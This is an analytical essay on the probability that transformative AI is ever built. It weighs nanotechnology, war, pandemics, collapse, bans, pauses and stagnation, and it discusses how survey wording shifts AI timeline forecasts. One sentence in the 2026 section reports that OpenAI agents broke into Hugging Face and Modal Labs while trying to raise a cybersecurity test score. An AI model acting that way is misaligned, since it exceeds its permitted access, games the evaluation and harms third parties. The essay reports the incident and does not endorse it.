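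Engineers could do a lot to prevent such an accident. Bostrom lists four precautions: avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, and design them so that almost any copying error stops them working. He therefore worried less about machines escaping by accident than about people releasing them on purpose.

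Drexler himself came to think the warning had done harm. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves. A factory fixed to a bench and fed with prepared chemicals could make parts for more factories, but it couldn't escape and feed on plants. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted people from serious issues, including strategic competition.

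That competition is the second danger, and the 2004 paper did not remove it. A bench-top factory that makes cheap medical devices can presumably make cheap weapons too. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against one. It would also be hard to regulate, because building one would require neither rare radioactive materials nor a large, conspicuous plant.

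Even without terrorists, rival states might not be able to avoid a war. Bostrom cites an argument that molecular manufacturing would be less stable than nuclear weapons, because each state would have a strong reason to keep enlarging its arsenal and, in a crisis, to strike first.

### Which technology should come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading opponent of building superhuman AI, once wanted to build it as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated that if work continued at its current pace, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. Each estimate assumed that none of the other technologies came first. He expected nanotechnology to lead rapidly to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. He therefore wanted AI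 by 2010, preferably by 2005, and thought this plausible because more investment could speed up AI relatively easily.

In a 1999 message, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a partly satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the message. It argues that people should be willing to spend an infinite amount of money on building friendly AI quickly because so many future lives might be at stake.

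Bostrom also thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, and gave a more careful argument:

1. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whichever technology comes first.
2. If superintelligence comes first, it could advise on policy and speed up work on defences, shortening the period in which dangerous replicators exist and good defences don't.
3. If nanotechnology comes first, it will do little to make superintelligence safer.
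4. Therefore it is better for superintelligence to come first.

The main exception he allowed was for anyone who thought uploading was a safer route to superintelligence than ordinary AI. They might prefer nanotechnology to come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

The argument supports building superintelligence before nanotechnology more strongly than it supports building it quickly. Its second step depends on the superintelligence being willing to help, and developers who hurry may have less time to ensure that. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among possible causes of extinction and a nanotechnology accident sixth.

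If a superintelligence killed everyone, the forecast that transformative AI will exist would still have been correct, so only disasters that happen first, such as a war, count against it. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%, but this doesn't imply a 75% chance that AI is ever built, because some of the 25% comes from AI.

Nanotechnology could also bring AI closer. Yudkowsky expected it to produce enormously powerful computers soon after it arrived. He thought that with enough computing power, even a crudely designed AI might improve itself to human level by searching through huge numbers of possibilities. He called preparing such a design in advance the single most effective strategy if nanotechnology came before AI.

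As a further precaution, he suggested "survival stations" in space, where a small population could outlast a war on Earth. He wrote that if intelligence survived anywhere in the Solar System, someone would eventually program an AI. On this view, a disaster would permanently prevent AI only if it killed everyone.

### The 2008 survey and the fading of the threat

Nanotechnology still ranked near the top in 2008, at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers.

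| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | 19% |

The median for weapons was ten times the median for accidents, in line with Drexler's revised view. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat all the figures cautiously. They had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also unlikely to be a representative sample of experts.

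Today the threat looks much more distant, because nobody has built an assembler. By 2000 researchers could move single atoms with a microscope, and IBM had spelled out its name in xenon atoms. But positioning a few atoms in a laboratory is very far from making useful objects in bulk. Even the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, is cautious about dates. Its *Singularity, part 4* expected that, without a major, well-funded effort, the first limited laboratory prototypes of nanomachinery would appear in 2030 or even 2040.

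Advanced nanotechnology may also need advanced AI. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* cites a prediction from Drexler's 1986 book that automated design systems would create nanosystems too complex for human designers. If he was right, the most dangerous kind of nanotechnology is unlikely to arrive long before AI that can do difficult engineering, and such AI might already be transformative.

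Bostrom points out that people can only observe a history in which they survived, so humanity's survival is poor evidence about how dangerous the past was, including whether nanotechnology was safe. Slow progress in the laboratory is better evidence, since people would also exist to observe a world in which nanotechnology had advanced quickly and done no harm.

### War and disease

Nuclear weapons, unlike assemblers, exist in large numbers, but it is doubtful that a nuclear war would kill everyone. The greatest danger would probably come after the explosions, if soot from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Bostrom noted that these climate effects were poorly understood, and that a future arms race could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did.

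Experts have been much too confident in predicting nuclear war before. According to Bostrom, the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

An engineered pandemic could in principle reach people whom a nuclear war would spare. The worst pathogen would kill nearly everyone it infected, but only after they had had a long time to infect others. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Even so, extinction would require a disease to reach nearly every isolated community and to overcome quarantine, natural resistance and vaccines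 in all of them.

Natural disasters add very little risk. According to Bostrom, an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years. Even if every one of these collisions caused extinction, the yearly risk would be only 0.0002%, and extinction would probably take a larger object.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gave the best-known set of estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from AI that doesn't share human values. Ord's definition of such a catastrophe covers extinction, but also any collapse or oppressive world order from which humanity never recovers. His main estimates were:

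- **unaligned AI:** 1 in 10
- **engineered pandemics:** 1 in 30
- **unforeseen risks from human activity:** 1 in 30
- **other risks from human activity:** 1 in 50
- **nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage:** 1 in 1,000 each
- **all natural risks together:** about 1 in 10,000

Ord did not list nanotechnology separately, though it had ranked joint first in 2008. He warned that any of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. Subtracting his AI risk from his total leaves about 6.7% for everything else, but combining the other entries gives closer to 9%, because he rounded them all.

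The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, produced lower estimates. Hadshar reports that it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialised in nuclear or biological risks. Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, of which AI accounted for about 0.4 percentage points. The median expert put it at 6%, and the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%.

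Both groups thought a lesser catastrophe was far more likely. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that by 2100 some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) gives newer estimates for a smaller nuclear disaster. The median expert gave a 5% chance (about 0.25% a year) that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. But ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of the world's population, and most such wars would at worst delay AI.

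### Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

Extinction ends the chance of anyone building transformative AI, but a collapse ends it only if the survivors and all their descendants fail to regain an industrial economy. If the yearly rate of extinction is $e$, the yearly rate of collapse is $c$, and a collapse has a probability $u$ of being permanent, then the rate of permanently preventing disasters is

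$$d = e + c \times u$$

Participants in the 2008 survey gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people but only a 1% chance of causing extinction. For an engineered pandemic, they put the chance of a billion deaths at 10% and the chance of extinction at 2%. Most of the disasters they expected would therefore leave survivors, so $u$ matters a great deal.

One reason to expect recovery is the number of survivors. If a disaster killed 99% of people, about 80 million would remain, far more than were alive when farming began. They would still have crops and animals that took their ancestors thousands of years to breed, along with books, tools and broken machines to study. They would also know that engines, vaccines and computers are possible, so they wouldn't have to discover everything by luck.

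Survivors would probably also have plenty of time to rebuild industry. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. If human survivors faced a similar risk of extinction and took 10,000 years to rebuild, the chance of dying out first would be only about 1%. A scattered, hungry population might be more fragile, and Bostrom wasn't sure whether people in stone-age conditions would be more or less resilient than other animals.

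A shortage of resources is a more serious obstacle. Bostrom warned that people may have used up too much of the easily available coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need to rebuild. The first industrial economies relied on coal close to the surface, and much of the coal that remains takes heavy machinery to reach.

Survivors could replace some of this. Ruined cities would still contain a great deal of refined steel and copper. Charcoal can smelt iron, as it does in parts of Brazil today, and rivers and wind can supply power. These sources might support a slower and smaller industrial revolution. It is harder to say whether they could support the enormous chip factories and power stations that AI seems to need, but if the economy eventually grew large enough to build them, slow growth would only have delayed AI.

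The historical evidence on whether civilisation would recover from such a disaster is mixed. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population without destroying its technology. After the western Roman Empire fell, many of its cities shrank for centuries, but learning survived elsewhere and later spread back. A worldwide collapse would leave no undamaged region to help. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would reinvent it if they lost it. Industrialisation began only once and then spread by imitation, so nobody knows how likely it was.

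Yudkowsky thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, perhaps in Australia, and set civilisation back by ten to fifty years. The race between AI and nanotechnology would then resume much as before. He suggested storing knowledge about AI in Australia, along with a time capsule that could last a thousand years. Ten to fifty years seems optimistic if most of the population has died. But if recovery were certain, even a thousand-year delay would barely change the probability that transformative AI is ever built.

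Permanent collapse looks much less likely than collapse. Bostrom similarly rated the permanent loss of humanity's potential without extinction as much less likely than sudden extinction. If there is a 10% chance of collapse in the next century and a 20% chance that it would be permanent, permanent collapse adds about 2 percentage points a century, or 0.02 a year, to an estimate for extinction. Ord's figures already include permanent collapse, so adding it to them would count it twice.

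### The race between AI and disaster

The remaining step is to compare the danger with the speed of AI. Let $a$ be the yearly rate at which transformative AI arrives, and $d$ the yearly rate of disasters that would permanently prevent it. If both rates stay constant, the chance that neither has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-(a+d)t}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. Adding up the chance that AI arrives at each moment, provided that nothing has happened before, gives

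$$P(\text{AI first}) = \int_0^\infty a\,e^{-(a+d)t}\,dt = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

The chance that AI comes before disaster depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $d$. Doubling both would make AI or disaster come sooner without changing the chance that AI comes first. Similarly, if a bag holds 20 white balls for every black one, the chance that the first ball drawn is white doesn't depend on how long someone waits to draw it.

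The 2026 LEAP forecasts for AGI imply a yearly rate of about 2%. The next table uses this rate as a stand-in for that of transformative AI and compares it with several estimates of the risk of disaster. Where possible, the table excludes deaths caused by advanced AI, since they could happen only after it had been built.

| Estimate of preventing disasters | Probability | Yearly rate $d$ | Chance that AI comes first |
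|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 99.6% |
| XPT experts, extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 98% |
| Ord, all causes except AI | 6.7% in a century | 0.07% | 97% |
| 2008 Oxford survey, extinction | 14% by 2100 | 0.16% | 92% |
| XPT experts, a tenth of humanity dies | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% | 87% |
| Rate needed for an 80% result | 39% in a century | 0.5% | 80% |

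Subtracting one median from another is rough, but the rows differ by so much that small errors hardly matter. Tripling Ord's risk estimate, as he allows, still gives 91%. The fifth row is still well above 80%, although it is deliberately too pessimistic because it counts every disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, including those caused by AI, as permanently preventing transformative AI.

The probability that transformative AI is ever built falls to 80% if $d$ is a quarter of $a$, or 0.5% a year. That annual rate is about seven times Ord's for non-AI risks, and it amounts to a 39% chance per century of extinction or permanent collapse before AI arrives. Anyone who puts the probability at 80% and attributes the rest to disasters should be willing to defend a risk about that high.

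Two members of Samotsvety put the lifetime probability of AGI between 80% and 90% because of possible catastrophes. If $a$ is 2%, their answers imply that $d$ is between 0.22% and 0.5% a year, three to seven times Ord's figure. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 30% was more extreme. It implied that disaster was more than twice as likely as AI in any given year, which made sense only because he expected nanotechnology to arrive ten years before AI.

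### What constant rates leave out

Disaster is much more likely to come first if AI is slow to arrive. In the calendar-year version of Davidson's model, the yearly chance of AGI after 64 years of failure was 1 in 364, or 0.27%. If that chance stayed constant, AI would come first only 80% of the time, given Ord's non-AI risk. The figure would be lower under Davidson's model, in which the yearly chance keeps falling as failures accumulate. Someone could therefore reach an 80% estimate by combining ordinary views about disasters with a very cautious view of AI progress.

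Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly rate for AI is equally likely to be 3.6% or 0.4%, which average 2%. With Ord's figure for $d$, AI comes first 98% of the time at the higher rate and 85% at the lower one. Her overall probability is 92%, not the 97% that the average rate would give. If AI turns out to be hard, humanity has to survive for longer to build it.

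The rate of disaster, $d$, may also change. It would fall if better vaccines, more stable politics or settlements beyond Earth eventually made civilisation secure. If $a$ is 2% and $d$ is 0.5% for fifty years and then zero, the chance that AI comes first is 86%, compared with 80% if $d$ stays at 0.5% for ever. New weapons could equally well raise $d$.

The value of $a$ should be a little above the LEAP rate of 2%, because $a$ is the rate of success in a world where no disaster has happened, and the LEAP forecasts already allow for disasters. The difference is small unless disasters are likely.

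The disasters are also not independent. A nuclear war could lead a desperate government to release an engineered disease, and a country with ruined hospitals would struggle to contain any epidemic. Adding up separate estimates can miss such combinations or count one chain of events twice. War could also affect AI development itself. It might destroy chip factories, but XPT forecasters also argued that it could start an AI arms race, according to Hadshar.

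AI itself may be the most important link between the two rates. Systems that make scientists more productive could also help a terrorist design a pathogen, or lead a government to strike before a rival gets too far ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Such an epidemic would be far too small to prevent AI permanently, but the fivefold increase shows how quickly $d$ might rise as AI improves.

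Building AI faster can't avoid this kind of danger. Suppose that in the last ten years before transformative AI, slightly weaker systems always create a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that permanently prevents it. Those years would remove nearly 10% of the chance that it is ever built, whether they begin in 2030 or 2130. Together with Ord's ordinary risk, this would reduce 97% to about 88%.

An AI system too narrow or unreliable to transform the world might also kill everyone, for instance if an army gave it control of weapons. The table assumes that all AI catastrophes come after transformative AI exists. If half of Ord's one-in-ten risk from AI came from weaker systems instead, the rate of disasters that prevent transformative AI would rise from 0.07% to about 0.12% a year, and the chance that transformative AI comes first would fall from 97% to 94%.

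## Bans, pauses and stagnation

Even if transformative AI is possible and civilisation survives, people might never build it. Governments could ban it permanently, or research could dwindle before it succeeds. Chalmers thought a lack of will or deliberate prevention was more likely than a disaster to stop AI. In 2026 several AI companies began asking for ways to slow down, but nearly all their proposals would only postpone AI.

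### Two kinds of plateau

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four scenarios in which AI doesn't destroy humanity over the next few thousand years. In two of them, nobody ever builds "extremely powerful" AI, meaning AI capable of threatening humanity's survival, either because the science proves too difficult (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Extremely powerful AI isn't quite the same as transformative AI, but the two overlap a great deal. For example, the philosophers think millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be enough to threaten humanity.

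Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a technical plateau would last. People who predict one argue that language models won't learn to plan just by getting bigger, and that developers will run out of human-written text. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these problems may matter more over decades than over millennia. They also expect that AI of roughly human ability could help design better AI.

A ban faces different obstacles. The world doesn't agree that AI could destroy humanity, companies and governments are tempted to build it, and a developer who wins the race collects the rewards while everyone shares the risk. Resisting AI will also get harder as people come to depend on it. The philosophers see three ways a ban could still happen. Governments could conclude after long debate that AI is too dangerous, or that it threatens their own power. AI systems could persuade people to stop. Or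 an accident could frighten everyone into agreement, especially if AI had clearly caused it and engineers had no easy fix. Safety work that prevents accidents therefore also makes a ban less likely.

Cappelen and colleagues invented several people with different views to show how the risk of destruction depends on these scenarios. The last column below multiplies the chances that each plateau fails to happen, giving the probability that somebody builds extremely powerful AI within a few thousand years, ignoring other disasters.

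| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Ban, if there is no technical plateau | Somebody builds extremely powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 67% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 81% |

"Optimist" here means someone who is optimistic about human survival. None of these figures is the philosophers' own estimate, though they reject the strong optimist's view as too confident.

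### The will to slow down in 2026

In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that states can force industries to do what they want in an emergency, but "we don't have an emergency". Cappelen and colleagues quote him to show how little agreement there was about the danger.

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry had become more worried. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Then OpenAI's agents broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

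In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and that progress would still seem fast. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.

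At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes both measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

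Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Critics were less impressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough once AI starts improving itself, in which case the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

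UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. The article also reports that OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the cost of human control.

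The companies want outside help because each loses by slowing down alone. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law might treat them as a cartel. The US government could impose a slowdown, but President Trump has opposed slowing down for fear that China would gain an advantage.

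Public opinion is more favourable to a slowdown. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping. If both articles describe the same poll, more than a tenth of the respondents wanted to stop.

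### Proposals to delay and proposals never to build

People who want to slow AI development may still want AI to be built. Amodei wants more time to make AI safe so that people can have its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

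In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the bill would pause advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The permanent ban might still allow some transformative AI, such as a system that does science about as well as people do but far more cheaply. The law would also apply only in the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.

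A delay lowers the probability that transformative AI is ever built only by leaving more time for a disaster to happen first. At Ord's rate for risks other than AI, about 0.07% a year, a six-week delay lowers the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A worldwide treaty that lasted two hundred years would lower it from 97% to 84%. A short pause could raise it slightly if developers used the time to prevent an accident that would otherwise have ruined civilisation or led to a lasting ban.

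### Whether a ban could last

A permanent ban has to hold in every country that could build the technology, and in every generation. If a ban had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of lapsing within a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

A 1% annual chance of a ban being broken isn't especially pessimistic. If ten states can build transformative AI, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% per year. With fifty such states, it would be about 5%. The number of capable states will probably grow as computers get cheaper.

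However, a ban doesn't have to last for ever to prevent AI permanently. It only has to last until something else ends civilisation. Let $\ell$ be the yearly rate at which the ban lapses, $d$ the rate of permanently preventing disasters, and $a$ the rate at which AI arrives once the ban has gone. If nobody ever renews the ban,

$$P(\text{ever built} \mid \text{ban}) = \frac{\ell}{\ell+d} \times \frac{a}{a+d}$$

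The first fraction is the chance that the ban lapses before a disaster, and the second is the chance that AI then arrives before a disaster. The table uses 2% for $a$ and Ord's 0.07% for $d$.

| Yearly chance that the ban lapses | Still in force after 100 years | Still in force after 1,000 years | Chance that AI is ever built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 57% |
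| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 12% |

A worldwide ban could prevent transformative AI for good if it were very durable, but a fragile one would make little difference. Someone who puts the probability that transformative AI is ever built at 97% without a ban would have to see a 42% chance of a ban to lower that estimate to 80%, if the ban had a 0.1% chance of lapsing each year. If the yearly chance of lapsing were 1%, even a ban that was certain to start would lower the estimate only to 90%.

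Cappelen and colleagues' "cultural plateau fan" must also believe in a very durable ban. Even if governments are certain to adopt the ban, its chance of lapsing each year can't exceed about one in 2,500 if it is to have a 30% chance of lasting 3,000 years. No modern treaty is old enough to show that a rate that low is realistic.

Renewing a ban each time it lapsed would help prevent AI from being built. If each lapse lasted only ten years and AI had a 2% chance of arriving in each of those years, it would have about an 18% chance of arriving during any one lapse. But 2% may be too low for later lapses. If Bostrom is right that neglected technologies get easier to develop, AI could be much more likely to arrive during a lapse in 2500 than during one in 2050.

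### Taboos, chips and a world authority

People have sometimes refused to use a technology they could develop. Cappelen and colleagues mention the strong taboo against human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. But a country gains little by cloning people, whereas one that built transformative AI might become far richer and stronger than its rivals.

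The abolition of chattel slavery is a better precedent in this respect, because slave owners gave up something very profitable. Abolition also took a long time to spread. Mauritania abolished slavery only in 1981. Illegal slavery still exists, but it doesn't undo abolition for everyone else, whereas one secret project could be enough to defeat a ban on AI.

Accidents have also stopped some technologies. The Hindenburg disaster ended passenger airship travel, though aeroplanes soon replaced it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities largely stopped ordering nuclear reactors, but two new ones started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their examples has held back a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

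AI is easier to police than cloning in one respect, because developers train large models on specialised chips that few factories can make. Governments could track those chips, restrict what their owners do with them, or forbid the most powerful ones. This might work well for decades, but it is less promising over centuries because better algorithms reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs. The brain uses little power, which suggests that no law of physics guarantees transformative AI will always need a large and conspicuous data centre. If it stops needing one, the ban might have to cover ordinary computers as well. Cappelen and colleagues mention outlawing programming languages as an extreme case.

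A stable world government could enforce such rules more reliably than a treaty between rivals, because it would have no foreign competitors and could watch every chip factory. It might also want the ban to protect itself, since transformative AI could help its opponents overthrow it. But empires and dictatorships have usually ended through succession quarrels, economic failure, revolt or foreign conquest, and a world government would still face all but the last. Its officials might also want AI for wealth or better surveillance.

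The world doesn't seem close to having such an authority. In a survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the American think tank CFR, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had, whereas a permanent ban would require countries to give up something whose benefits none of them has yet seen.

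### Stagnation

AI research could also fade away without anyone deciding to stop it. The most familiar way is for investors to lose patience. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and recovered both times. Another crash would probably delay transformative AI rather than prevent it, since the published research and much of the hardware would remain.

A shrinking population is a more lasting problem. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) assumes that growth depends on people making discoveries. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children each on average. If that became permanent worldwide, the population would shrink towards zero.

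In the simplest version of Jones's model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If it grows at a rate $g$ today and the population falls at a rate $\eta$, the total growth still to come is finite:

$$\ln\frac{A_\infty}{A_0} = \int_0^\infty g\,e^{-\eta t}\,dt = \frac{g}{\eta}$$

$A_0$ is today's stock of knowledge and $A_\infty$ is the level it eventually approaches. If knowledge is growing by 1% a year and the population is falling by 0.5% a year, knowledge levels off at about 7.4 times its current level. That may or may not be enough to build transformative AI.

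If the yearly chance of success stays constant, AI will almost certainly arrive eventually as long as anyone continues the research. In Jones's scenario, though, that chance would fall along with the number of researchers. A yearly rate that starts at 2% and falls by 1% of its value each year adds up to only 2 over all future time, which leaves a chance of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, that AI never arrives.

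The danger is much smaller if the decline starts late. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would keep growing until the 2080s, and the LEAP forecasts imply roughly a 73% chance of AGI by 2085. If the number of researchers began to fall only then, by 1% a year, the chance that AGI never arrives would be 14% of the remaining 27%, or about 4%.

Even 4% may be too high. The number of researchers can rise while the population falls, because only a small share of people do research and many talented people in poor countries never get the chance. Groups that have large families would also make up a growing share of the population, and might eventually reverse the decline. But discoveries seem to be getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers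 as in the early 1970s. If AI is like that, the yearly chance would fall even if the number of researchers stayed constant.

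## How question wording and answer scales pull estimates to the middle

The calculations so far have used forecasters' numbers as given. But the number a person gives can change a great deal with the wording of the question and the kind of answer it allows. Some wordings and answer formats make forecasts earlier or later. Others push them towards 50%, which can make confident forecasters look undecided as a group.

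### Tasks and occupations

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those in the two earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). For the latest round, in December 2024, the organisers invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the sample underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues.

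This round put the 50% date at 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for automating every occupation. Both questions require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the forecast by 56 years. Eight years of AI progress shifted the date for HLMI by about a third as much, 19 years, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. The gap between the two wordings has been shrinking, though. It was more than a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

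Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 round and treated the questions about tasks and occupations as different wordings of one question. With the survey's usual method of combining answers, the chance that AI arrives by 2110 is 80% when the question asks about tasks and 50% when it asks about occupations, a difference of 30 percentage points.

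The two questions also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. That can't easily explain the gap, because respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that rules out automation by 2110 at nearly 40%. The occupations question also follows questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. People who have just thought about surgery may have its difficulties in mind, while "every task" is abstract enough to read without thinking of specific difficulties.

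Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, which is the forecast for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, and one also gave the forecast for occupations.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half the respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the probability that it happens within a stated number of years. The table shows the median answers from 2023.

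| Question | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 40 years away. Answers about single occupations differed in the same way. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073, the median was 90%. Among those who named a year for a 90% chance, more than 85% chose a year before 2073.

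Nobody has established why people give earlier forecasts when asked to name a year. One possible reason is that asking when an event will reach a 90% chance suggests it will happen eventually, while asking about the next ten years makes it easy to answer 0%.

Both formats also obscure how confident respondents are. Those who name years can't report a probability above 90%, so someone who is 91% sure that HLMI will ever exist looks the same as someone who is 99.9% sure. Those who give probabilities can write any figure from 0% to 100%, but they can also write 50% when they have no idea.

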